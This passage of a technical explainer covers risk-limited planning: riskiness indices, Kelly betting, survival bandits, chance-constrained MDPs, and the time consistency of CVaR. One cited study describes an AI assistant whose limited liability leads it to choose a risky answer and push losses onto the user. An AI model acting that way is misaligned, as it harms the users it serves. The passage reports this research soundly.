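For the gamble of 120 or −100, S is about 602. The exponential is the utility function behind entropic risk. A person with this utility function accepts the gamble if their degree of caution, γ, is below 1/S, is indifferent at 1/S, and refuses above it. A riskier gamble has a larger S, so only less cautious people accept it.

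The two indices are close here because Foster and Hart's equation also describes a person with logarithmic utility and wealth R who is indifferent between accepting and rejecting the gamble. Such a person's aversion to small bets is 1/R, or 1/600. The indices can differ widely when a gamble includes a rare disaster. A gamble with a 99% chance of winning 100 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000 has an S of about 296, while its R is just over 1,000. R must always exceed the largest loss of a discrete gamble, because otherwise a single loss could bankrupt the agent. An agent with 500 that used S as its critical wealth would accept this gamble and have a 1% chance of going bankrupt.

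S is also connected to ruin, through a result from insurance mathematics called Lundberg's inequality. If an agent starts with wealth w and takes independent copies of the same gamble forever, never refusing, the probability that its wealth ever reaches zero is at most e^(−w/S). The equation that defines S keeps the average of e^(−wealth/S) at its starting value, e^(−w/S). Each ruined run contributes at least 1 to that average, so the fraction of runs that end in ruin cannot exceed e^(−w/S). With wealth of 600, the bound for the gamble of 120 or −100 is 37%. Lowering it to 5% takes wealth of about 1,800, or three times S. This wealth requirement seems to me more useful than R for someone with a risk limit, because it bounds the probability of ruin over all time and R does not.

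### The Kelly rule

An agent that can choose the size of its bets can follow the Kelly rule, which John Kelly proposed in 1956, and bet the share of its wealth that maximises the average growth of log wealth. For the gamble that gains 120 or loses 100 with equal probability, the rule is to take one copy for every 1,200 of wealth, which risks 1/12 of the agent's wealth. Foster and Hart's limit allows the agent to risk up to 1/6, where average growth is zero. For any gamble with two equally likely outcomes, the Kelly bet is exactly half the largest bet that Foster and Hart's rule permits.

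A Kelly bettor never loses everything, because each bet is only a share of the money left, but can come close. Cook and Flaherty (2024), in *Hedging in Sequential Experiments*, consider even-money bets on a coin that lands heads three times in four. The Kelly share is one half, so each toss multiplies wealth by 3/2 or 1/2. Three tails at the start, which happen one time in 64, leave the bettor with 1/8 of the original money. Cook and Flaherty's bettor is a scientist who uses the bets to test a hypothesis, and they point out that such a loss may amount to ruin for a scientist on a limited budget.

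The rule also relies on the odds being right. If the coin is fair, betting half of one's wealth on each toss leaves average wealth unchanged, but one head and one tail multiply wealth by 3/4. In the long run, wealth goes to zero with probability 1. Wang, Agrawal and Ramdas (2026), in *Almost sure null bankruptcy of testing-by-betting strategies*, study this decline to zero for strategies whose wealth grows exponentially when there is an edge to exploit.

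### When the odds must be learned

An agent that doesn't know the odds has to gamble to learn them, and it may go broke before it has learned enough. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) analyse this problem in *The Survival Bandit Problem* as a version of the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options ("arms") with unknown rewards. In their version, the agent adds each reward to a starting budget B and must stop permanently if the budget reaches zero. Their main example is a medical trial in which an ethics committee sets the point at which too many patients have done badly.

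In the ordinary problem, an agent can spend the early rounds trying everything, because a few bad results hardly affect a long total. Here the early rounds are the dangerous ones. If an arm pays +1, 0 or −1, and +1 is more likely than −1, an agent that always plays it is ruined with probability

(P(−1) / P(+1))^B

Lundberg's bound on the probability of ruin is exact when wealth moves by at most one unit at a time. With a budget of 10, repeatedly playing an arm that gains one unit 60% of the time and loses one unit 40% of the time leads to ruin with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%.

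Now suppose there are two arms and the agent doesn't know which is the good one. A policy that always plays the first arm has the 1.7% risk of ruin if that arm is good, but is certain to be ruined if that arm loses more often than it wins. Riou and colleagues prove that no policy has the lowest probability of ruin for every possible set of arms. Similarly, for any policy, there is some set of arms on which another policy earns more total reward, by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

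If each arm gets a share of the budget, the benchmark is the product of the probabilities that each arm would exhaust its share. A policy with a lower probability of ruin than this benchmark on some set of arms must have a higher one on another. A simple family of policies called EXPLOIT matches the benchmark exactly by playing an arm only while its losses are within its share. With shares of 5 and 5, a 60% arm and a losing arm, the probability of ruin is (2/3)⁵ × 1 = 13.2%, almost eight times what it would be if the good arm were known.

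EXPLOIT policies can abandon a good arm forever after a few unlucky results, which reduces their reward. The paper's improved policy starts the same way, but each time its budget passes another milestone, it treats everything it has as a new budget and tries all the arms again. This resembles the rover's renewal error, except that each new allowance comes with a larger reserve. The added risks shrink geometrically, so their sum is finite, about two in a billion in the example. For rewards of −1, 0 and +1, Riou and colleagues prove that a version tuned to the number of rounds is Pareto-optimal in terms of reward, meaning that no other policy does at least as well on every set of arms and better on some.

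The safest arm does not always have the highest average reward. An arm that wins 10% of the time, loses 1% and otherwise does nothing earns an average of 0.09 per round, while the 60% arm earns 0.2. With a budget of 5, the safer arm ruins the agent in one run in 100,000, and the 60% arm in about one in eight. An agent that knew this would build up a reserve with the safer arm and then switch to the 60% arm.

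### Caution and recklessness near zero

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) examines how the threat of running out of resources changes the behaviour of an agent that knows the odds and only wants the highest average total. Ruin ends all future earnings, which favours caution. But the agent can't lose more than it has, which economists call limited liability. This makes large losses look smaller than they are, which favours risk.

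The balance depends on the budget and on how many rounds remain. An agent with plenty of money chooses the option with the highest average reward. With little money and many rounds left, it favours survival because it has a lot of future earnings to protect. With little money and few rounds left, it takes gambles with large possible gains and disregards the size of the possible losses.

The paper illustrates this with an AI assistant whose budget is the user's goodwill. A vague request for more detail always earns 1 point. A moderate answer earns 10 points with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer earns 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. If the user's goodwill stands at 10 and one round remains, the assistant can lose at most 10, and the user bears any loss beyond that. The assistant's averages are then 1,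 8 and 9, so it gives the very detailed answer.

A larger penalty does not help. If the penalty for the worst outcome were a million points instead of 100, the assistant would still lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the designer can instead raise the reward for an action that never leads to the bad outcome, as long as that action shares no outcomes with the risky one. A longer horizon also makes the agent more careful, though the designer may not be able to extend it far enough.

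In a similar problem, five language models each had $1 and a choice between a silver coin that always paid $1 and a golden coin that won or lost $10 with equal probability. If wealth cannot fall below zero, the best first choice in a three-round game is the golden coin, with an expected final wealth of $6.88 against $6.50 for silver. In a ten-round game the best first choice is the silver coin, which all five models chose. In the three-round game, the three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3) chose gold when the prompt told them to take as much time as they needed, and silver when it told them to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose silver.

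The paper presents these results as qualitative only, and the ambiguous prompt is another reason for caution. It said that play would stop when the money ran out, but not whether the player would still owe any debt. If the debt counts, silver is the correct choice in both games, so the models that chose it may simply have interpreted the rules differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's printed calculations treated the debt inconsistently, capping the loss at zero wealth in the three-round game but charging the full $10 in the ten-round game.

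## How is the best policy under a limit on failure found?

The rover's operators could work out the risk and average return of all 1,024 policies and choose the one with the highest average return among those with a risk under 5%. With thirty legs, there would be over a billion policies, so planners need methods that avoid checking every one. The standard methods assume the planner knows every probability in the model, so an agent that still has to learn them needs other guarantees.

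### A linear program over visits

Geibel and Wysotzki showed that assigning a penalty of 1 to a failure turns the chance constraint into a limit on the average penalty per run. This works only if each run is penalized at most once. If runs continue after a failure, the planner can add a flag to the state that records whether a failure has happened, and apply the penalty only at the first failure.

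Total reward and total cost are both sums over steps, so their averages depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state. Let y(x, a) be the average number of times per run that it takes action a in state x. Finding the best policy is then a linear program, which means maximising a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums:

maximise Σ y(x, a) r(x, a)

subject to Σ y(x, a) f(x, a) ≤ ω

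and, for every state x′ that is not a failure state, Σ y(x′, a) = p₀(x′) + Σ y(x, a) P(x′ | x, a)

Here r is the average reward of an action, f is the chance that it leads straight to failure, and p₀ is the chance that a run starts in x′. The last line means that the agent acts in a state exactly as often as it arrives there. No y may be negative. The planner divides y(x, a) by the total number of visits to x to get the policy's probability of choosing a in x.

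For the rover, let sₜ and hₜ be the probabilities that it reaches leg t and then goes the safe way or the short way. A short leg earns 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 points on average, so the program is

maximise Σ (sₜ + 2.97hₜ)

subject to 0.01 Σ hₜ ≤ 0.05, s₁ + h₁ = 1 and sₜ₊₁ + hₜ₊₁ = sₜ + 0.99hₜ

The 5% limit on crashes has become a limit of five on the average number of short legs the rover attempts. A rover that plans five short legs attempts only 4.90 on average, because it sometimes crashes before the fifth, so this plan leaves a little of the limit unused.

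The best policy takes the safe way on the first four legs, the short way on leg five with probability 0.104, and the short way on all of the last five. The short legs come last because a crash forfeits the points from all later legs. Always taking the short way on a sixth leg would raise the average return but break the limit.

| Plan | Probability of a crash | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ten safe legs | 0% | 10 |
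| Five short legs, then five safe | 4.90% | 19.31 |
| Five safe legs, then five short | 4.90% | 19.56 |
| Four safe, one short with probability 0.104, five short | 5.00% | 19.75 |
| Four safe legs, then six short | 5.85% | 21.38 |

Without randomisation, each policy has one fixed risk, and there may be no good policy whose risk is exactly 5%. Choosing between two policies by tossing a weighted coin can give any risk between theirs. Geibel and Wysotzki cite a proof that, with one limit and the same discount factor for rewards and costs, the best policy needs to randomise in at most one state, which for the rover is leg five.

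Planners disagree about whether to use randomised policies. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, favour them because they can earn more under the same limit. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, prefer deterministic policies, which are easier to interpret and to repeat. Another drawback of randomising is that the 5% risk is an average over the coin toss. Once the toss selects six short legs, the rover faces a risk of 5.85%. The coin toss gains the rover only 0.19 points, so its operators might reasonably do without it.

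### Finding the right penalty

Dynamic programming solves an ordinary MDP by working backwards from the last step. It cannot directly enforce a limit on risk over the whole run, because how much risk is acceptable on leg seven depends on the risk in the rest of the plan. But it can handle a penalty, so in the Lagrangian method the planner deducts M points for a crash, solves the resulting problem, checks the risk of the solution and adjusts M.

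Let V be the best average score, after penalties, from the legs that follow the current one. The safe way is worth 1 + V and the short way is worth 0.99(3 + V) − 0.01M, so the short way is better when

M < 197 − V

On leg ten, V is 0, so with a penalty of 192 the rover should take the short way, which is worth 1.05. Working backwards, V is 1.05 at leg nine, 2.09 at leg eight, 3.12 at leg seven and 4.14 at leg six, and the short way is still better on all four. At leg five V is 5.15, so the right-hand side falls to 191.85 and the safe way is better. V is even larger on the earlier legs, so the rover takes the safe way on those too.

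This is the plan with five short legs, but only penalties between about 191.8 and 192.9 produce it. A slightly larger penalty gives four short legs, and a slightly smaller one gives six. A guess is unlikely to land in that range, but the planner can find it by starting with one penalty that is too low and one that is too high, then repeatedly halving the gap between them. This works because raising the penalty never raises the risk. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, search this way and then mix the policies from the two ends of the gap. For the rover, the mixture is the coin toss between five and six short legs.

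The method also bounds how much better any other permitted policy could be. If a penalty of M gives a policy with risk ρ, below the limit ω, no permitted policy can outscore it by more than M(ω − ρ). For the rover's five short legs, that bound is 192 × 0.00099, or about 0.19 points.

If coin tosses are not allowed, there may be no penalty that gives the best policy. Suppose a mission has three plans, which earn 10 points with no risk, 12 points with a 4% risk and 20 points with an 8% risk. Under a 5% limit, the 12-point plan is the best single choice. No penalty selects it, because it beats the 10-point plan only if the penalty is below 50 and the 20-point plan only if the penalty is above 200. Ayton and Williams give a similar example with a limit that rises with the reward. With coin tosses, the agent could use the 20-point plan five times in eight and the 10-point plan otherwise, for an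 average of 16.25 points at exactly 5% risk.

### Dividing the limit between steps

An aircraft's position can take infinitely many values, so its planner cannot list every state. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) uses risk allocation, which gives each constraint its own share of the risk budget. The chance of violating at least one constraint is never more than the sum of the chances of violating each one (Boole's inequality), so shares that add up to 1% keep the flight's chance of failure to at most 1%.

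Each share of the allowed risk then determines a safety margin. If errors in position follow a normal distribution, limiting the chance of crossing a boundary to 0.1% means planning to stay at least 3.09 standard deviations away from it. With the margins fixed, finding the best path is an ordinary optimisation problem.

How the planner divides the budget affects how good the plan can be. Dividing the rover's 5% equally would give each leg 0.5%, which is too little for any short leg and would leave the rover with 10 points. For an aircraft that passes ten boundaries with a total budget of 1%, equal shares of 0.1% require a margin of 3.09 standard deviations at each boundary. If only two of the boundaries are near its route, those two could have almost 0.5% each, which would reduce their margins to about 2.58.

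Iterative risk allocation improves the division of risk in rounds. The planner starts with some division, finds the best path for it, and calculates the path's actual risk at each boundary. Where that risk is well below the boundary's share, the planner moves some of the share to boundaries where the margin is constraining the path. It then finds a new path and repeats the process. According to *RADMPC* (2018), which applies the technique to several vehicles at once, the total cost never rises from one round to the next. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) gives the spare risk to waypoints where the path exceeds its share, so the planner reaches a permitted path in fewer rounds.

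When there are no obstacles, Ono and colleagues find the division and the path together by solving one convex optimisation problem, which computers can do reliably. Obstacles make this harder because the path can pass on either side of each one, so their planner searches over the combinations. In one of their scenarios, a small automated aircraft flies from Provincetown to Bedford, Massachusetts, with at most a 0.001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. The guarantee assumes linear dynamics and normally distributed disturbances.

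The method is conservative, meaning stricter than the limit requires, because Boole's inequality counts a run once for each thing that goes wrong in it. This hardly matters for independent and rare failures like the rover's, but it matters more when failures happen together. If a drop in the wind overloads ten power lines at once in 1% of cases, the lines' risks add up to 10%, although the chance of any overload is 1%. *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020), a paper on scheduling power grids, describes the excess caution as significant even when the risk is divided in the best way. Control engineers still use the inequality, and *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) recalculates the shares while the system is running.

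### Landing on Mars

A plan that fixes every control in advance cannot respond to events along the way. In *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) instead compute a full policy that a spacecraft can store as a table and consult as it goes. When the Curiosity rover landed in 2012, the descent took 7 minutes and a signal to Earth took 14, so nobody on the ground could have intervened. For the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity, operators decided whether to correct the course before entry by checking whether the probability of a safe landing exceeded 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity.

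The algorithm combines Boole's inequality with the search for a penalty. It counts the time steps that the spacecraft spends outside the permitted region, and requires the average count to stay within the risk limit. For a given penalty, it works backwards from the last step to find the best action in every state, then calculates the average count under that policy. A root-finding routine picks the next penalty to try. The search typically finished in 10 to 30 rounds.

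In the simulated Mars landings, the model had four million states at each time step. The terrain came from images and measurements by the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, according to NASA Tech Briefs (2013). Ono and colleagues report that the resulting policies were close to the best possible and only slightly more cautious than the limit required. Any excess caution comes from runs with more than one violation. Adding a flag for the first failure would remove it, while at most doubling the number of states.

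*A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach*, by Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram, adds the drive after landing for a rover that NASA was considering for 2018. The model has four decision stages, and the aim is to drive as little as possible while keeping the probability of mission failure below a limit. Planners can use it to compare a riskier landing near the target with a safer one that needs a longer drive.

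### How hard the problem is

A computer can solve the linear program in time polynomial in the number of states and actions if the policy may randomise. Ayton and Williams note that the problem is NP-complete if the policy must be deterministic. No known algorithm solves all NP-complete problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The reason is easier to see if each of the rover's legs has a different risk and reward. Choosing which legs to drive the short way is then like packing valuables into a bag with a weight limit, where a poor early choice can leave some of the limit unused because no remaining item fits. A coin toss lets the planner pack a fraction of an item, such as the rover's 0.104.

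Even polynomial time is too slow when the number of states is enormous. Brázdil and colleagues tested a robot that collects gold in a maze. Each piece of gold doubles the number of states, because the state must record which pieces are left. Ayton and Williams consider an exploration problem with eight possible moves and four possible measurements after each. Nine moves give 32⁹ possible histories, or about 35 trillion.

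### Vulcan

Ayton and Williams designed their algorithm, Vulcan, to search only part of such a problem. They use the term execution risk for the probability that the agent will fail later on, given its history so far. For a history h followed by action a, it is

er(h) = r(h, a) + Σ P(h′ | h, a) er(h′)

where r is the chance of failing on the next step and the sum covers the safe histories h′ that could follow. The execution risk at the start is the risk of the whole policy. To check it, a planner has to know what the agent would do on every branch, including those the search has not reached.

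Vulcan therefore uses a test that applies to one history at a time. For a complete safe history with step risks r₁, r₂, …, let S be the product of all the terms (1 − rᵢ), which is the chance of surviving those steps. The test is

(1 − S) / S ≤ ω

The left-hand side is the odds of failure along that history. Ayton and Williams prove that its average over all runs, counting failed runs as zero, equals the policy's risk. So if every safe history satisfies the condition, the policy is within the limit.

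Vulcan searches with a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique also used by the Go program AlphaGo. It follows one sampled history at a time to the end, favouring actions that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. If the history fails the test, Vulcan deletes the history's last action. If that leaves no actions to choose from at some point, it also deletes the action that led there. Finally, Vulcan checks outcomes of the chosen policy that the sampling missed.

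This test is too strict for the rover. Five short legs have odds of failure of 0.0490 / 0.9510, or 5.15%, so Vulcan would reject them and choose four, which average 17.70 points. This loss is avoidable with a fixed limit. If no safe history has odds above c, the risk ρ is at most c(1 − ρ), because only safe runs contribute to the average, so ρ is at most c/(1 + c). A planner could therefore allow odds of up to ω/(1 − ω), which is 5.26% for the rover, and the five short legs would pass.

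Testing every history separately causes a different loss. Suppose a dust storm closes the short way for the whole journey in half of all runs. In the other half, the rover could take all ten short legs, and the risk across all runs would be only 4.8%. Vulcan would reject this policy because the histories without a storm fail the test when taken alone.

The loss in earnings was small in the experiments. One experiment used a game with three slot machines, any of which could break down and end play. Over games of two to eight moves, the policies that passed the test earned between 0% and 3.3% less than the best deterministic policy. In a ten-move game, an earlier search algorithm called RAO* took 3,516 seconds to find the best policy. Vulcan always returned a complete policy within 310 seconds, and its policies earned 1.2% less on average. If the search stops early, the guarantee covers only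 the part of the policy it has explored.

### RAlph

RAlph, the algorithm of Brázdil and colleagues, replans at every step. It builds a small search tree from the current state and uses a predictor, trained on earlier runs, to estimate the reward and risk beyond the tree. It then solves the linear program for the tree alone, samples an action from the resulting probabilities, and observes what happens.

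RAlph updates the limit before the next step. Suppose the limit is 60% and the agent takes an action that fails half the time. If the agent survives, its remaining risk may be at most 20%, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The same rule prevents the rover's renewal error. After one short leg, the rover's 5% limit becomes (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.99, or 4.04%. After five, it is 0.104%. Dividing this by the 1% risk of one more short leg gives 0.104, the probability in the linear program's solution.

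The update is harder when an action has several safe outcomes, because the risk on the branches that did not happen also counts towards the limit. RAlph assumes that the agent would have taken the lowest possible risk on those branches. If this is too optimistic, the overall risk can exceed the limit. The predictor can also be wrong. If no plan seems to meet the limit, RAlph relaxes the limit to the lowest risk it can find. Brázdil and colleagues acknowledge that they give up formal guarantees for speed.

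RAlph's measured risk stayed within the limit in all the reported tests, each of which averaged about 1,000 runs. In one maze with a limit of 10%, it failed in 0.1% of runs, while an older algorithm with the same number of simulations per step failed in 65%. In the largest maze, with 6.5 million states, it averaged 1,311 points under a 10% limit and 1,276 with no limit. Removing a limit cannot make the best policy worse, so RAlph had not found the best policy when there was no limit.

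### Saving money by failing

In the rover problem, the rover loses points if it crashes, so crashing on purpose doesn't help. It would help if the aim were to use as little battery as possible. A rover that drove into a ditch at the start of 5% of its runs would avoid using battery on all ten legs of those runs and still meet its 5% limit.

Schmid and colleagues illustrate this flaw with a one-step problem. An agent can do nothing, which has a cost of 0 and always fails, or make an attempt, which has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. The requirement is a 25% chance of success. The policy with the lowest average cost makes the attempt only half the time, which meets the requirement exactly at an average cost of 0.5. Always making the attempt would double the chance of success, but also the average cost. A successful run has a cost of 1 under both policies, so the first policy has a lower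 average cost only because it sometimes makes no attempt.

This may be acceptable when failure is mild, as when an office is a few degrees too warm for an afternoon, but an airline should not count the fuel saved by a crash as a benefit. Schmid and colleagues therefore minimise the cost of safe runs only. If they simply ignored the cost of failed runs, an agent could avoid the cost of a high-cost run by failing. Their method instead gives each run a weight between 0 and 1 and applies it to both the cost and the safety requirement. Failed runs get a weight of 0, but so do safe runs whose cost is too high, so the agent gains nothing by making them fail.

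In the one-step problem, always making the attempt is now only as good as making it half the time, so the planner needs a second optimisation to choose the safest of the tied policies. Schmid and colleagues found no such ties in their larger tests. The method also has to track the cost so far, which multiplied the number of states in those tests by 225.

The tests used a simulated robot that had to reach a target with a probability of at least 60%. On a map with a narrow gap between obstacles, failed runs under the standard method had an average cost of only 0.68, because the robot mostly stayed near its starting point. Successful runs took the long way round and had a cost of 16.23. With the new method, the robot tried to go through the gap, which raised the cost of failed runs to 6.75 and lowered the cost of successful runs to 14.31. On a map with no such shortcut, the cost of successful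 runs hardly changed, falling from 16.38 to 16.23.

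## Can a limit on the worst outcomes be kept consistently over time?

The planning methods in the previous section limit the probability of failure. When losses vary in size, operators may prefer to limit CVaR, the average result over the worst stated fraction of runs. Results here are returns, so a higher CVaR is better. Limiting CVaR is harder over a sequence of decisions, because an agent may find a good plan at the start and later have a reason to abandon it.

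Suppose an agent's situation depends on a fair coin. On tails it loses 20. On heads it can either decline a gamble and receive 0, or accept it and win 10 or lose 4 with equal probability. The operators require the average over the worst 75% of runs to be at least −14. Judged before the coin toss, the two plans have a CVaR of

decline: (0.5 × (−20) + 0.25 × 0) / 0.75 = −13.33

accept: (0.5 × (−20) + 0.25 × (−4)) / 0.75 = −14.67

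Only declining meets the limit. But suppose the coin lands heads and the agent now averages the worst 75% of the outcomes still possible. Declining is worth 0 and accepting is worth (0.5 × (−4) + 0.25 × 10) / 0.75 = 0.67, so the agent accepts the gamble. An agent that always reasons this way breaks the operators' limit.

Time consistency means that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best at later steps. *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal version for risk measures. If two plans have the same costs up to some later time, and the first is at least as good from then on, the first must not be judged worse now. The two plans here, which differ only after heads, show that CVaR at a fixed level fails this test.

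### Why averages can be split into steps

A planner that maximises the average return can work backwards, because the overall average is a weighted sum of the averages that follow each possible first step. In the coin example, it is 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × V, where V is the average after heads. Anything that raises V raises the overall average, so the planner can choose what to do after heads without considering tails.

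With CVaR, the choice after heads does depend on what happens after tails. Before the toss, the worst 75% of runs consists of every run with tails and the worse half of the runs with heads. If the agent accepts the gamble, every run in that half loses 4. After the toss lands heads, only the runs with heads remain, and the worst 75% of them also includes half of the wins, so the gamble looks better than it did before the toss.

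The reversal can also go from bold to cautious. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) describes an agent that receives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that wins 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 2 with probability 0.1. At the start, the worst 10% of runs are exactly those that reach the choice, so the agent values the gamble at its average of 0.7 and prefers it to 0. If the agent reaches the choice and then considers the worst 10% of outcomes from that point, they consist only of the loss of 2, so it takes the 0.

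### Committing to the first plan

One solution is to judge every decision from the start of the run and make the agent remember whatever it needs to do this. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published a method of this kind in 2011. It uses another formula for the CVaR of a return X:

CVaR(X) = the maximum over z of z − E[(z − X)⁺] / α

Here (z − X)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below a target z, or zero if it does not. For a fixed target, chance affects the formula only through the average shortfall, so the planner can work backwards as usual. The shortfall depends on the whole return, so each state must also record the points earned so far, a technique called state augmentation. The planner then searches for the best target.

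In the coin example the best target is 0. After heads, declining has no shortfall and accepting has an average shortfall of 2, so the agent still declines. For a fixed target, the formula also turns a limit on CVaR into an expected-cost constraint, which the linear program from the previous section can handle. With a target of 0, a CVaR of at least −14 requires an average shortfall of at most 0.75 × 14 = 10.5. Declining meets this limit with an average shortfall of 10, while accepting exceeds it with 11.

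The drawback of this approach is the larger state. A rover that earns whole points over ten legs has at most 31 possible running totals, which is easy to manage. If rewards can take any value, the running total can too, and it may have no natural bounds. The agent also has to keep acting on the target chosen at the start, even when a fresh calculation would lead to a different choice.

### An error in a popular method

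In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed recording a risk level instead of the running total. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so a planner can cover the range with a grid. The idea comes from describing CVaR as a worst case, in which an opponent may multiply probabilities by up to 1/α. If the opponent changes the weight on a branch from p to w, the agent should use a risk level of αw/p on that branch. In the coin example, the opponent puts a weight of 2/3 on tails and 1/3 on heads. The risk level after heads is 0.75 × (1/3) / (1/2), or 50%. The gamble is worth −4 over its worst 50%, so the agent declines, as planned.

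This split gives the correct CVaR for a fixed policy that does not depend on the risk level. Chow and colleagues also used it to search for the best policy, and many later papers adopted their method. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that this second use is wrong.

The error concerns who moves first. To find the best CVaR, the agent has to choose a policy and the opponent then chooses the weights that hurt it most:

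maximum over policies of (minimum over weights)

The step-by-step method reverses the order:

minimum over weights of (maximum over actions)

The agent now chooses its actions after seeing the weights, which can only help it. The second number is therefore never lower than the first, but it can be higher. Chow and colleagues had assumed the two were equal.

Hau and colleagues' counterexample has one decision. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and state 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, a safe action gives 0, while a risky one gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The measure is the average reward over the worst 50% of runs. The safe policy scores 0 and the risky one scores −14, so the best possible value is 0.

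The step-by-step method gives 4. If the agent were committed to the safe action, the opponent would put all the weight on state 1, and the value would be 0. But an agent that could see this would use a risk level of 100% there and take the risky action, which is worth 40 on average. The opponent therefore does best by putting a weight of 0.6 on state 1, where both actions are then worth 0, and state 2 contributes 0.4 × 10 = 4. No policy achieves this value. An operator with a limit of 2 would wrongly conclude that it could be met, and a finer grid of risk levels would not correct this error.

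Hau and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the problem because the split works for evaluating a policy. It can also give the right answer in planning, as it does in the coin example, so a few successful tests are weak evidence that it is reliable. The correction contradicts optimality claims in several papers and affects applications such as motion planning for automated vehicles, but it does not affect methods that record the running total.

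Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain how the method can choose a bad policy. If a policy's actions depend on the risk level, the opponent cannot change the weights without also changing the actions, so it may be unable to reach the worst case for the actions the agent actually takes. The calculated value can overstate the policy's true CVaR but never understate it, so the search for the highest value favours policies with large errors. In a problem with three actions, also taken from Hau and colleagues, the method chose the second action at a starting level of 50%, although the third was best.

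The same problem undermines another supposed advantage of the method, that one policy would work for every starting level. The best plans for starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% require three different actions in the same state, even though the recorded risk level there is 50% in each case. No single deterministic rule based on the state and risk level can follow all three. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each level of caution.

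This error does not affect every tail measure. Hau and colleagues prove that a similar split works for planning with value at risk (VaR). Given a required return, the agent divides the allowed probability of missing it among the branches. The agent chooses both this division and its actions, so the order of those choices does not matter. But a split that other researchers had proposed for entropic value at risk (EVaR) fails even when the policy is fixed.

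### Applying the measure at every step

Another solution is to make the fresh calculation part of the definition of risk. Andrzej Ruszczyński's nested measures, introduced for MDPs in 2010, start with the last step and apply a measure such as CVaR to its costs. They then treat the result as a cost at the step before and apply the measure again:

ρ₀(c₀ + ρ₁(c₁ + ρ₂(c₂ + …)))

Here cₜ is the cost at step t and ρₜ is the measure applied at that step. The overall measure is time-consistent by construction, since a lower risk at a later step can never raise the risk at an earlier one. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, prove that planners can find the best policy by working backwards, under continuity and compactness conditions on the model. The policy depends only on the current state and the time, so planners don't need to track a running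 total of costs.

The result is harder to interpret. In the coin example the nested CVaR of accepting the gamble is

(0.5 × (−20) + 0.25 × 0.67) / 0.75 = −13.11

This would pass a limit of −14, but the average over the worst 75% of complete runs is still −14.67. Meeting a limit on nested CVaR therefore does not guarantee meeting the same limit on CVaR. Bäuerle and Glauner relate nested measures to robust planning, in which an opponent can change the probabilities at every step. An operator who distrusts the model at every step might want a nested measure, but it is not an average over a stated fraction of runs.

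More often, people criticise nested measures for being too cautious. Gagne and Dayan extend their example so that a loss of 5 can occur after four unlucky moves in a row, each with probability 0.1, which gives a chance of one in 10,000. At every step, the worst 10% of cases consists entirely of the unlucky move, so nested CVaR treats the loss of 5 as certain. An agent that uses it therefore prefers a sure loss of 4, although the ordinary CVaR of taking the risky route and then the safest option along the way is −0.005.

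The opponent can multiply probabilities by up to 1/α at each step, so over n steps a single path can gain a factor of up to (1/α)ⁿ. A level that seems moderate for one decision can therefore be extremely cautious when applied at each of a hundred steps. A level closer to 100% at each step would reduce the caution, but no simple rule converts a limit on the whole run into levels for the steps.

Ahmadi and colleagues use nested measures both as the objective to minimize and as limits, for problems such as a Mars rover with a fuel budget. Such problems are generally not convex, and the researchers concede that finding the best policy may be hopeless. Their method gives a lower bound on the objective for any permitted policy, and a policy that is simple enough to run on a robot but may not be the best.

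### Entropic risk and its exact recursion

With entropic risk, the nested value and the value for the whole run are the same. If L is the total loss and s is the state reached after the first step, then

E[e^(γL)] = Σ p(s) E[e^(γL) | s] = Σ p(s) e^(γ e_γ(L | s))

where e_γ(L | s) is the entropic risk of the total loss once the agent has reached s. The risk at the start depends on later decisions only through these numbers, and reducing any of them reduces the total. A planner can therefore work backwards exactly as it does with averages.

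In the coin example, an agent with γ = 0.1 accepts the gamble and one with γ = 0.2 declines it, with the dividing line at about 0.14. Each agent makes the same choice before and after the toss. The losses on tails do not affect the choice because choices under entropic risk do not depend on wealth, and past gains or losses only change wealth. This independence from wealth makes the measure consistent over time, although it seemed hard to accept for someone facing ruin.

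If the planner discounts later losses, the agent becomes gradually less cautious as the run goes on, because discounting makes losses smaller and entropic risk produces less caution about small losses. Its policy may then assign different actions to the same state at different times.

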